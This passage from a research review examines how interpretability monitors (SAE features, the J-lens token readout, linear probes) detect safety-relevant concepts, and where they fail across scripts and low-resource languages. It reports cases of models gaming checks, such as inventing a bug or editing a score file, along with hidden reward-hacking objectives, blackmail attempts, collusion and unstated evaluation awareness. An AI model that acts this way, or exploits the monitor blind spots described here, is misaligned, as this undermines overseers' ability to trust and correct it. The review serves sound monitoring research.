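| English and a Russian paraphrase | Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share little except their meaning, so an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13, is good evidence that many features respond to meaning. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

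To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model then removed those whose Neuronpedia labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language instead of content. If a remaining label is accurate, its feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often it wasn't:

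| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

For example, a feature in layer 40 labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The label alone gives no reason to expect this.

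Karne's feature selection exaggerates the difference between English and Serbian. Every feature had already responded to the English original, so an English paraphrase was an easy test, but none had to respond to Serbian to be included. Karne therefore treats the measured gap as an upper limit. Selecting features on Serbian and then testing them on English would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

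The ratio between the two alphabets is more trustworthy because neither form of Serbian was used in the selection. Russian was, and since it shares an alphabet and many words with Serbian Cyrillic, any effect on the ratio should have favored Cyrillic. The ratio was similar with labels from another language model (1.36 at layer 53), and it reached 1.33 in Gemma-3-12B and 1.18 in Gemma-3-1B. Karne did not test labels outside the Gemma family.

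The miss rates combine poor labels with poor coverage of Serbian. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed, even counting partial matches. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had responded in English and Russian to a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. So the label was often too narrow to describe what the feature responds to in any language, though this was a small sample with one annotator.

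### Do token counts explain the gap?

Gemma's tokenizer averages 1.24 tokens per word for the English sentences, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Serbian Latin and 2.26 for Serbian Cyrillic. Miss rates rise in the same order at every layer.

The amount of training text probably falls in that order too. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in recent Common Crawl archives, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Karne cites an estimate that 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The order of the miss rates therefore fits both explanations. Russian and Serbian Latin are the most informative comparison because they need almost the same number of tokens per word but have average miss rates of 15.3% and 22.2%. This difference favours the training data explanation, although Russian also benefited from the selection.

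Karne tested the role of tokenization more directly by comparing the two versions of each Serbian sentence. The Cyrillic version had 5.4 more tokens on average. If finer tokenization changed the features, feature overlap should have been lower for sentences with a bigger difference in token count. The correlation was only −0.17, so this difference explained about 3% of the variation in overlap.

This result is evidence against extra tokens being the main cause, but not against other effects of tokenization, such as where a word is split. Two versions of a word can both take three tokens, even if one is split into familiar word parts and the other into rare fragments.

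The features also came only from the last token of each sentence. Most of these sentences end in a full stop, which is the same character in both alphabets, and by then the model has had the whole sentence to assemble its words. A monitor that reads every position would also process unfinished words mid-sentence, where splitting should matter most. Karne tried averaging over all positions, and changing the alphabet still disturbed the features least, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer.

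The correlation is also limited because it uses the overlap between whole sets of features, averaged over all layers. The difference in miss rates between the alphabets was negligible at layer 16 and largest at layer 53. Deep layers prepare the next token, which usually differs between the two alphabets. Features for those tokens could displace features for content, and counting the input tokens wouldn't reveal this. A shortage of Cyrillic text in the training data for the model or the SAE could produce the same pattern.

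### Romanized text

Two months before Karne's larger study, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used software to romanize text (write it in Latin letters) in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and compared the SAE features and neurons associated with each language before and after. The overlap was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Even romanized Hindi with and without accents (*dhokhā* and *dhokha*) had largely different sets of features and neurons.

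The studies conflict mainly because they compared different features. Karne included every feature active at the last token. Verma and colleagues included only features that distinguish one language from others, and writing systems are among the easiest ways to tell languages apart. Suppose a sentence activates 20 features, of which 16 depend on its content and 4 on its language. If writing it in a new script replaces only the 4 language features, the two versions share 16 of the 24 features active in either, an overlap of 0.67. The overlap among the language features is zero, so both studies' findings would hold for this model.

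The selection rule probably lowered the overlap further. To qualify, an SAE feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature that dropped from 98% to 95% after romanization would leave the set, even though it had hardly changed.

The texts also differed. Serbians write in both alphabets, but Karne points out that the kind of romanized text that software produces is rare in training data. Model size seems less important. Verma and colleagues mainly used models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, but the overlap stayed low at 8 and 9 billion, and Karne found substantial overlap between the Serbian alphabets even at 270 million.

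Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization isn't responsible because the overlap stays low in the middle layers, well after tokens enter the model. That argument is weak by itself, since a model that fails to combine unfamiliar fragments in the early layers will carry the failure into later ones. Their translation test is better evidence. Llama-3-8B translated romanized Russian into English almost as well as ordinary Russian, with similarity scores of 0.67 for romanized text and 0.75 for ordinary text. It must have represented the meaning of most of the words, yet its Russian-associated features still changed with the script. For Japanese, the scores were 0.14 and 0.67, so a failure to represent the meaning of romanized words could account for much of the change there.

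In another experiment, the researchers disabled neurons that are associated with a language and stay the same when its words are shuffled. Hindi output then mixed scripts inside single words. For instance, Gemma-2-2B wrote *malaria* as मलेria. Disabling random neurons didn't have this effect. A model that writes a word in several tokens has to stay in the same script from one token to the next, and these neurons seem to help it do so. Such features are useful to the model, but a monitor could use them to identify the script, not the meaning.

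### Number, tense and word endings

Token readouts handle word endings such as the Turkish negative *ma* badly. A feature could represent the grammatical meaning directly, whatever letters express it.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for SAE features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used sentences in 23 languages that linguists had annotated for properties such as number, gender and tense. For each property and language, they trained a probe on vectors from the middle layer and identified the 32 features that most influenced its output. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it grammatically.

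The probes depended on the shared features. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%.

Changing a single feature could also alter the grammar of a translation, for instance turning the present tense into the past. This worked in English, French, German and Turkish, usually without affecting other properties. For some properties one feature often wasn't enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each language and property. Still, these results are stronger evidence than the probes alone, because they show that the features affect what the model writes.

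The SAEs were trained on mostly English text and still found grammatical features that several languages share, so balanced training data isn't necessary for finding them. The SAEs might still miss distinctions that English lacks. The study covered only properties annotated in at least six languages, which leaves out the rarer ones.

Brinkmann and colleagues also added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence before training the probes. This avoids the problem of split words, since a feature counts wherever it is active. But the test can't show whether a plural feature is active at the noun, at its ending or several tokens later. A monitor would need this information to identify which word is plural, or which verb is negated.

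Other features belong to one language. Andrylie and colleagues searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B with a method called SAE-LAPE, which measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread across languages. If $p'_k$ is the feature's rate of activity in language $k$, rescaled so that the rates for all languages add up to one, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A low score means the feature is specific to few languages. With three languages, a feature whose activity is split 80%, 10% and 10% scores 0.64, while an even split scores 1.10. The researchers also required each feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other language.

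Of about two million features, 540 met these conditions across 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on most other languages, so the model uses these features. English was an exception, perhaps because its features are more finely divided.

Many features in early layers responded to suffixes, prefixes and word stems, while those in later layers responded first to phrases and then to style. This is direct evidence that SAEs can pick up parts of words. However, a feature active on a tenth of all tokens must track something very common, so the method would miss an ending that appears once a page, even if that ending reverses the meaning of a sentence.

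The labels of these features can be wrong about the language. One feature is classed as Japanese because it is active most often in Japanese, but it also responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. A Turkish feature responds to verb endings in Romance languages. The labels come from the examples that activate each feature most strongly, so Andrylie and colleagues warn that a label may describe a different language from the one in which the feature is usually active. When another language model used the labels to predict where features would be active, 85% of its positive predictions were correct, but it found only 64% of the active cases.

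The tokens these features promote also change with depth. In early layers they are mostly general tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, and tokens from the feature's own language become more common in later layers. A VocabProj label for a Turkish suffix feature in an early layer could therefore consist of unrelated English words.

Negation matters most for telling a plan to deceive from a promise not to, and it is one of the less settled cases. Brinkmann and colleagues found similar amounts of sharing across languages in Llama and Aya for most grammatical properties, but negation was an exception. A negation feature that works across languages in one model may therefore have no equivalent in another.

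## Which safety concepts a token-based monitor can name

A safety monitor can use a token readout in two ways. A program can raise an alarm whenever a token on a chosen list scores highly, or a reader, human or AI, can look at the top entries and judge what they mean. Both depend on the vocabulary, which leads to an argument that such monitors cover some concepts worse than others even in English:

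1. The monitor can catch a concept only through tokens that are on its list or that a reader can interpret.
2. Some concepts that matter for safety have a single-token name, and others don't.
3. When a model uses a concept without such a name, it doesn't always activate a related concept that has one.
4. The monitor will therefore miss some concepts more often than others.

The J-lens's dependence on tokens is hard to dispute, and Barez and colleagues list it first among the method's limitations. But a monitor can detect a concept through a list of related words. To track whether Qwen3-8B treats a statement as false, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts appearances of 15 English and 35 Chinese words in the J-lens's top ten. The list includes *confused* and *misunderstanding*, so the count could also rise if the text merely confused the model. The Chinese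 words come from the model's own written reasoning, so this way of building a list wouldn't work for a concept that the model never writes about.

### Where single words were enough

Some of the clearest successes come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can test ways of finding it. One had learned to exploit biases in reward models, as had the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes, and it hid this from users.

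In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the start of this model's answers. *Reward* and *bias* appeared among the top 25 tokens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective, and neither appeared when they applied the logit lens to the flawed model.

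No single token could name the whole objective, but two of its main parts have common one-word names, *reward* and *bias*. The researchers also knew the objective when they chose which words to count. Someone who didn't know it would have had to pick those two words out from ordinary entries such as *chat*, *assistant* and *bot*.

A second model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned as a result. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted *fake*, *trick*, *fraud*, *secretly*, *hidden* and their variants in the top ten. These words were common when the researchers made the answer begin with "I", and almost absent in a normal model. They were less common over the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely, which is closer to how a monitor would be used.

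The words were already common before reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when the model had trained only on documents describing the cheats, so they may partly reflect what it had read. Later safety training made the words less common, but the model still misbehaved on longer coding tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers also found revealing words while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. *Panic* appeared at the comma where it changed plans, and *fake* appeared on the verb *add*, before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system, and *manipulation* appeared as it typed the false values.

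One of the audit cases also shows how a monitor that flags *hiding* could raise a false alarm. The model silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, but *hiding* appeared in the readout before the tool had returned the wrong answer, probably because the instructions described tool calls as private.

These examples are mostly hand-picked, so they don't show how often the J-lens misses a problem. The model organisms may not be typical either. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which includes the J-lens among its tools, concludes that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it.

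### Concepts without a word of their own

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, *doubled* appeared among its active token directions, and replacing it with *tripled* changed the answer from 49 to 70. Nothing comparable appeared for adding seven. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may also treat "add seven" as one operation, for which the vocabulary has no word. This is only one problem and the explanation is tentative, but the difference is what we would expect if token-based tools can name only concepts that have a one-word name.

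Among the harder cases, compound terms are the easiest. In the earlier example of suspicious search results, a program could look for *prompt* and *injection* together, as a reader would. *Fake*, *fraud* and *poison* also appeared in that example. *Prompt* alone would be a poor alarm because it also appeared at the start of ordinary answers. A phrase readout could name the attack directly if its list included *prompt injection*.

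More abstract ideas can appear only as a few loosely related words. In one transcript, a model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. An AI agent using the J-lens had to judge whether the model recognized that its answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The agent found the words *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, and called the evidence inconclusive.

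On the claims about this transcript, the agent averaged 4.5 out of 10, while an agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) scored 10. The two did about equally well on four of the six transcripts. But the NLA agent had an advantage because the researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier NLA findings.

Some plans depend on who does what to whom, which a list of tokens doesn't record. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to one example, collusion between AI agents. The tokens *secret* and *agreement* would fit both a colluding agent and one reading an ordinary confidentiality contract.

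Researchers can sometimes turn a relation into a yes-or-no question. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with 16 pairs of customer records. In each pair, one record shows that the customer is entitled to something and the other shows that the customer is not. The paper subtracts the J-lens score for *no* from the score for *yes*, both at the end of the question and when the model starts to answer. Researchers can then check whether the difference changes between the model reading the question and giving a deceptive answer.

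No token means "this customer is entitled to a refund", but the tokens *yes* and *no* are enough to test for that concept. The method can detect it only because the researchers wrote the question, so the same score would mean something else after a different question.

### Scoring word lists for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. No single token stands for "evaluation awareness", but many related words have their own tokens. In the blackmail scenario, *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the readouts early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 such tokens from the readouts and ablated their directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's explicit mentions of a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

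Nanda points out that the ablation may only stop the model from writing words such as *test*, and that omitting those words could itself change what the model does next. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the tokens affect behaviour than that they capture a belief the model doesn't state.

About a third of the 28 tokens are fragments, such as *hypoth*, *simul* and *evalu*. Unlike *black*, each begins only a few closely related words, so splitting a word doesn't always cause a problem for a monitor.

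For a simpler measure, the researchers compared the average log-probability of two words with that of 100 unrelated words, such as *recipe* and *guitar*:

$$s = \operatorname*{mean}_{w\,\in\,\{\textit{fictional},\,\textit{simulation}\}} \log p_w \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{controls}} \log p_c$$

NLAs had already flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken awareness. The score $s$, averaged over the middle layers, separated these positions from the unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

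An AUC of 0.853 may not be enough for something this rare. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised an alarm on 5% of the unflagged positions would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. Over all 94,000 positions, that would mean about 86 correct alarms and 4,700 false ones.

When researchers rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all eleven, significantly on eight. But only 12 of 16 evaluation suites scored higher on average than real coding sessions, and only 10 scored higher than real chats.

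*Fictional* can also cause false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues note that it could appear in a discussion of novels, and in their own experiments it often ranked highly when a model was playing a character. A monitor that used this word to detect evaluation awareness would probably flag a lot of ordinary role-play.

### A model that marks when it recognizes a test

Checking a monitor against NLAs compares one imperfect tool with another. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a more direct check in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed someone was evaluating it, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. Telling the model it was not being evaluated cut the symbol's rate to under 1% on every dataset where they tried it. On one set of harmful requests, telling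 it the opposite raised the rate from 5% to 94%.

They then tested whether the J-lens could predict the symbol from groups of tokens, which they call buckets. They recreated the two-word score with its 100 control words. They also tried *evaluation* and *deployment* alone, with variants in spacing and capitalization, and two longer lists, one for evaluation that includes *test*, *exam*, *graded* and *placeholder*, and one for deployment that includes *customer*, *production* and *real*. Combining the buckets in different ways gave 22 scores.

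The table gives the AUC just before the model began to reason, which was the best position. The right-hand column subtracts the score of the longer deployment list from that of the evaluation list:

| Prompts | *Fictional* and *simulation* | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
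| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

As precautions, Donnelly and colleagues used a lens fitted on the original model, which had never learned what § meant, and chose the layers in advance from the range that Gurnee and colleagues had identified. They also found the BBH result unreliable, because each BBH prompt began with either *Answer* or *Make*, and that difference alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median for the longer lists falls to 0.657.

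Even that figure is probably too high, because the longer lists were chosen as the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions. The AUC on WildChat also fell from 0.821 to 0.663 when the system prompt included a statement that the model was being evaluated.

The choice of words made a large difference even though many suitable single tokens were available. This is likely because evaluation awareness covers several different ideas. *Fictional* fits a staged story about a company's emails but not a multiple-choice exam. This model used § mostly for prompts that looked like test questions and hardly responded to hints that a user might be testing it.

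The result also weakens the case that missing tokens are the main obstacle. If they were, linear probes and activation oracles should have done better than the J-lens, because neither has to express its answer as a ranking of tokens. Neither did better, with a median AUC of 0.661 for the best linear probe and 0.632 for the best activation oracle.

The labels may explain some of the poor performance. The model could recognize a test while reasoning, after the researchers had taken their measurement. They also labelled each prompt from a single answer. The overall rate of § stayed stable over eight repeats, but different prompts could have produced the symbol each time.

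### Related words as stand-ins

The strongest reply to the argument is that a monitor can detect a concept without its name. In the blackmail scenario, *leverage* and *threatening* both appeared before the model had written anything, so a monitor that looked for those two words would have flagged the transcript.

Models tend to activate related words together. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After the model had read the first few, nearly all 80 were among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer, including words it hadn't read yet. A concept without a token could plausibly activate related words in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

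Related words work less well when they are also common in harmless text. *Leverage* is an ordinary word in finance, and a company's crisis plan could easily contain *threat* and *scandal*. A longer list would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Another language model could use the surrounding text to filter out false alarms, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest for *fictional*, but it would need enough context to tell a harmful plan from a discussion of one.

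Sometimes no useful related token appears. In another transcript from the auditing test, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model answered in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word *vodka*. The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those positions, so either it missed the concept or the NLA was wrong. A missing token probably doesn't explain this, since *Russian* is a common English word.

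It is also unclear how much such words add to what a monitor could learn from the transcript. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reader reports testing the J-lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a method based on word counts in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

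Related words help in some cases and fail in others. None of these studies compared how often each happens for safety concepts that have a single-token name and for those that don't, so how much the two groups differ is unknown.

### Behaviour that bypasses the readout

A model may also carry out a well-practised behaviour without activating any of the words for it. In the calculation above, 21 appeared as if already worked out, and changing the directions for 4 and 17 barely affected the answer. The model apparently added 4 and 17 outside the part of its vectors that the J-lens reads, even though both numbers have names.

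Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. A larger vocabulary wouldn't help with that. The coding organism's deception words became more common during the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat, which is some evidence that harmful habits don't become automatic quickly. But this is only one model, and longer training could have a different effect.

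They recommend the J-lens as a way to flag transcripts for review that takes little compute, but "do not feel comfortable" claiming that it is sufficient for monitoring alignment. Their reasons include automatic behaviour and the single-token limit. They also found positions where the top tokens made no sense to them, and could not tell whether these were noise or concepts without a single-token name. Ignoring every unreadable list could therefore mean missing some of the cases that are most important to catch.

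## Whether internal safety monitors work equally well across languages

A monitor that misses some concepts in English could miss more of them in Amharic or Telugu. The claim that token-based monitoring is uneven across languages rests on three premises:

1. Tools that read a model's internal vectors detect harmful content less well in some languages.
2. The loss is larger for tools tied to tokens, such as the J-lens, than for other tools, such as probes.
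3. Tokenization causes the extra loss, and not scarce training data or the model's weak grasp of the language.

Probes don't need a vocabulary entry for what they detect, so if a probe fails in Amharic, a missing token can't be the reason. Several studies from 2026 tested probes and similar directions across languages, and their main results seem to conflict.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

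Models trained to refuse harmful requests often answer the same requests in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measures this gap in three models across 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, but only 43.9% in the six that each make up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

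A model may answer a harmful request because it failed to recognize the harm or despite recognizing it. To tell these apart, the researchers subtracted the average last-token vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, using only the ten high-resource languages. They then scored prompts in the other languages by their inner product with the resulting direction. The AUC, here the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all.

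The harmful prompts still outscored the harmless ones, but their scores were lower than in English. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide whether a prompt was harmful. If it was, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors, and if not, they removed it. The table gives the model's selectivity in the six low-resource languages, which is its refusal rate for harmful requests minus its refusal rate for harmless ones, in percentage points:

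| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Of the harmful requests that the models still failed to refuse, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% in Qwen but missed 94% in Gemma. A monitor would have raised an alarm for the flagged requests in Qwen even though the model answered them. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a similar gap in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, where the refusal mechanism is present but doesn't activate.

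A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor works. Refusal rates and monitor performance can also diverge in English. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a graphic description of violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score (0.998), while a probe for unsafe answers correctly gave it a low one (0.069).

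The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper is stronger than its conclusion, which is only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The information could still be weaker in some languages.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A high AUC can also come from an easy test. If the harmful prompts are about bombs and the harmless ones are about recipes, a probe can tell them apart by topic or style without representing harm. Even in English, probes can rely on single words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word *emergency*.

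Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested how much this matters across languages. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to machine translations in nine languages. The easy test compared harmful instructions with ordinary ones from an unrelated collection. The hard test used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe questions containing dangerous-sounding words (how to kill a computer process, for instance) with unsafe questions in similar wording. The table gives the AUC:

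| Language | Easy test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
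| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe performs almost equally well across the languages on the easy test, but on the hard test it is close to guessing in Amharic. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold flags 10% of harmless prompts, a monitor using this probe on Qwen would catch over 99% of harmful prompts in English, about 44% in Swahili and about 14% in Amharic.

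Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, not just the threshold. Their result is the best evidence for the first premise, and it held in both models. However, the harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, so the change in harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. Keeping the harmful prompts the same would make the comparison cleaner.

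Translation errors could also affect the results, so the researchers translated each prompt back into English and measured its overlap with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal overlap, but on Qwen the AUC fell between the tests by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor translation therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in Telugu. But a safe question in XSTest may differ from an unsafe one by a single word, and a general overlap score could miss an error in that word. Amharic had by far the worst translations, so its result is the least certain.

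Even the high English scores on XSTest may depend on the choice of test. Balani and Panda cite work by Schwarz in which a probe's AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones more closely in topic and form.

### Translated and localized prompts

Most of these prompts are translations, which may not resemble what people write. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The speakers then rewrote each prompt to fit local contexts and ways of speaking. For each language ℓ, the researchers computed the difference $r_\ell$ between the average vectors for harmful and safe prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

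$$\text{retained} = 100\times\frac{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}$$

For the translated prompts, Swahili on Llama retained 27.3%. The other eleven combinations of language and model in the main results ranged from −7.4% to 8.6%.

These figures measure how much of the English gap between harmful and safe prompts remains in another language, while AUC depends on the gap relative to the spread of scores. The figures can therefore be low even when the AUC is above 0.85. Suppose harmful prompts score on average 10 points higher than safe ones in English and 1 point higher in Twi. Twi retains only 10% of the English gap, but if the Twi scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is still 0.92.

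This can't explain all of the disagreement, because six of the twelve values were negative. A negative value means harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The study therefore conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' study for Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5. The two studies used almost the same layer, 16 and 15, so the conflict more likely comes from the prompts or from building the direction with English alone.

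Localizing the wording changed the retained share by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the vectors for the two versions were very similar. The low values therefore don't seem to come from unnatural translations. However, the localized prompts also started as translations, so text originally written in these languages remains untested.

The study also measured how likely the models were to begin a response with any of a list of standard refusals. The average probability was about 1%. This overstates the failure, because the models could have refused in other words. But in one case Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so understanding the language was clearly not the problem there.

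### Why training on ten languages changed nothing

Li and colleagues retrained a harmfulness probe on 6,000 prompts in each of ten languages, including Tamil, Georgian and Yoruba. Its average AUC across four models was 0.006 lower than that of a probe trained only on English. This result is not evidence that language doesn't matter.

But the change was from 0.503 to 0.497, so neither probe did better than guessing. The test prompts mixed English with another language, and the probes failed even on the items labelled as English, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.58 for the original probe. On ordinary English prompts in the same study, harmfulness probes averaged 0.98. When the researchers repeated the retraining, the average change was again close to zero, but the effect on Mistral flipped from +0.033 to −0.034. The experiment shows that adding languages to the training data didn't fix this test,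 but it can't show whether a working probe covers languages evenly, because these probes failed in every language.

McKenzie and colleagues did have a working probe, and they found no significant effect of language across English, French, German and Hindi. That fits the other results, because these languages have plenty of training text. The researchers also filtered out ambiguous examples, which makes their test closer to the easy one that Balani and Panda used.

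The first premise is well supported for harmful requests in a few low-resource languages, provided the test includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It may not hold for every property a monitor might detect. Balani and Panda cite a study by Datta and colleagues in which hallucination detectors lost far less accuracy in low-resource languages than the models did.

### How tokenization could hurt a probe

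A probe doesn't need a token for a concept, but it still reads vectors at token positions, so tokenization could affect it in at least three ways.

The monitors in the studies by Aziz, Balani and Oppong and their colleagues all read only the last token of the prompt. Evidence of harm from earlier in the prompt has to reach that position through attention, and splitting words into more pieces puts more tokens in between. Balani and Panda suggest that this may weaken the signal. They also cite Doda, who found that evidence can be present at earlier positions and disappear before the last one.

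McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways for a probe to combine token positions on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes that used every token did best, and those that read only the last token did consistently poorly. But the researchers didn't check whether this disadvantage grows with the number of tokens per word. Reading the last token can still work well. Li and colleagues did this in English and got AUCs above 0.95 in the middle and late layers. Balani and Panda placed each prompt in the model's chat format, which normally ends with the same marker in every language, so their probe was probably not reading part of a word.

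Using every token can cause a different problem. A mean probe with weights $\theta$ averages its score over all $S$ vectors $a_s$ in the text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\theta\cdot a_s$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. In a 20-token English prompt where one threatening word scores 8 and the other tokens score 0, the average is 8/20 = 0.4. In a language that splits each of those words into five tokens, the prompt has 100 tokens. If only the last token of the threatening word carries its meaning, as the research on word assembly suggests, the average falls to 8/100 = 0.08. If all five carried the meaning equally, it would stay at 0.4. A probe that uses the highest score of any token would avoid this dilution, but it did worse overall in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues. None of the studies here measured dilution across languages.

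The most direct evidence concerns thresholds. In this example, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones average 2. In the other language, the averages are 3.5 and 1.

| | English | Other language, English threshold | Other language, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 97.7% | 30.9% | 89.4% |
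| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.3% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The AUC hardly changes, but a monitor with the English threshold misses more than two thirds of the harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that thresholds from high-resource languages often worked badly in other languages, especially on Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to improve classification. Calibration on one low-resource language also carried over to others almost perfectly on Gemma, but much less well on Llama.

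These tests show that thresholds matter, but they don't show that tokenization shifts the scores, because scarce training data could shift them too. Resetting a threshold can't help much when the two groups of scores overlap almost completely, as they did for Amharic on the hard test.

### From miss rates to missed passages

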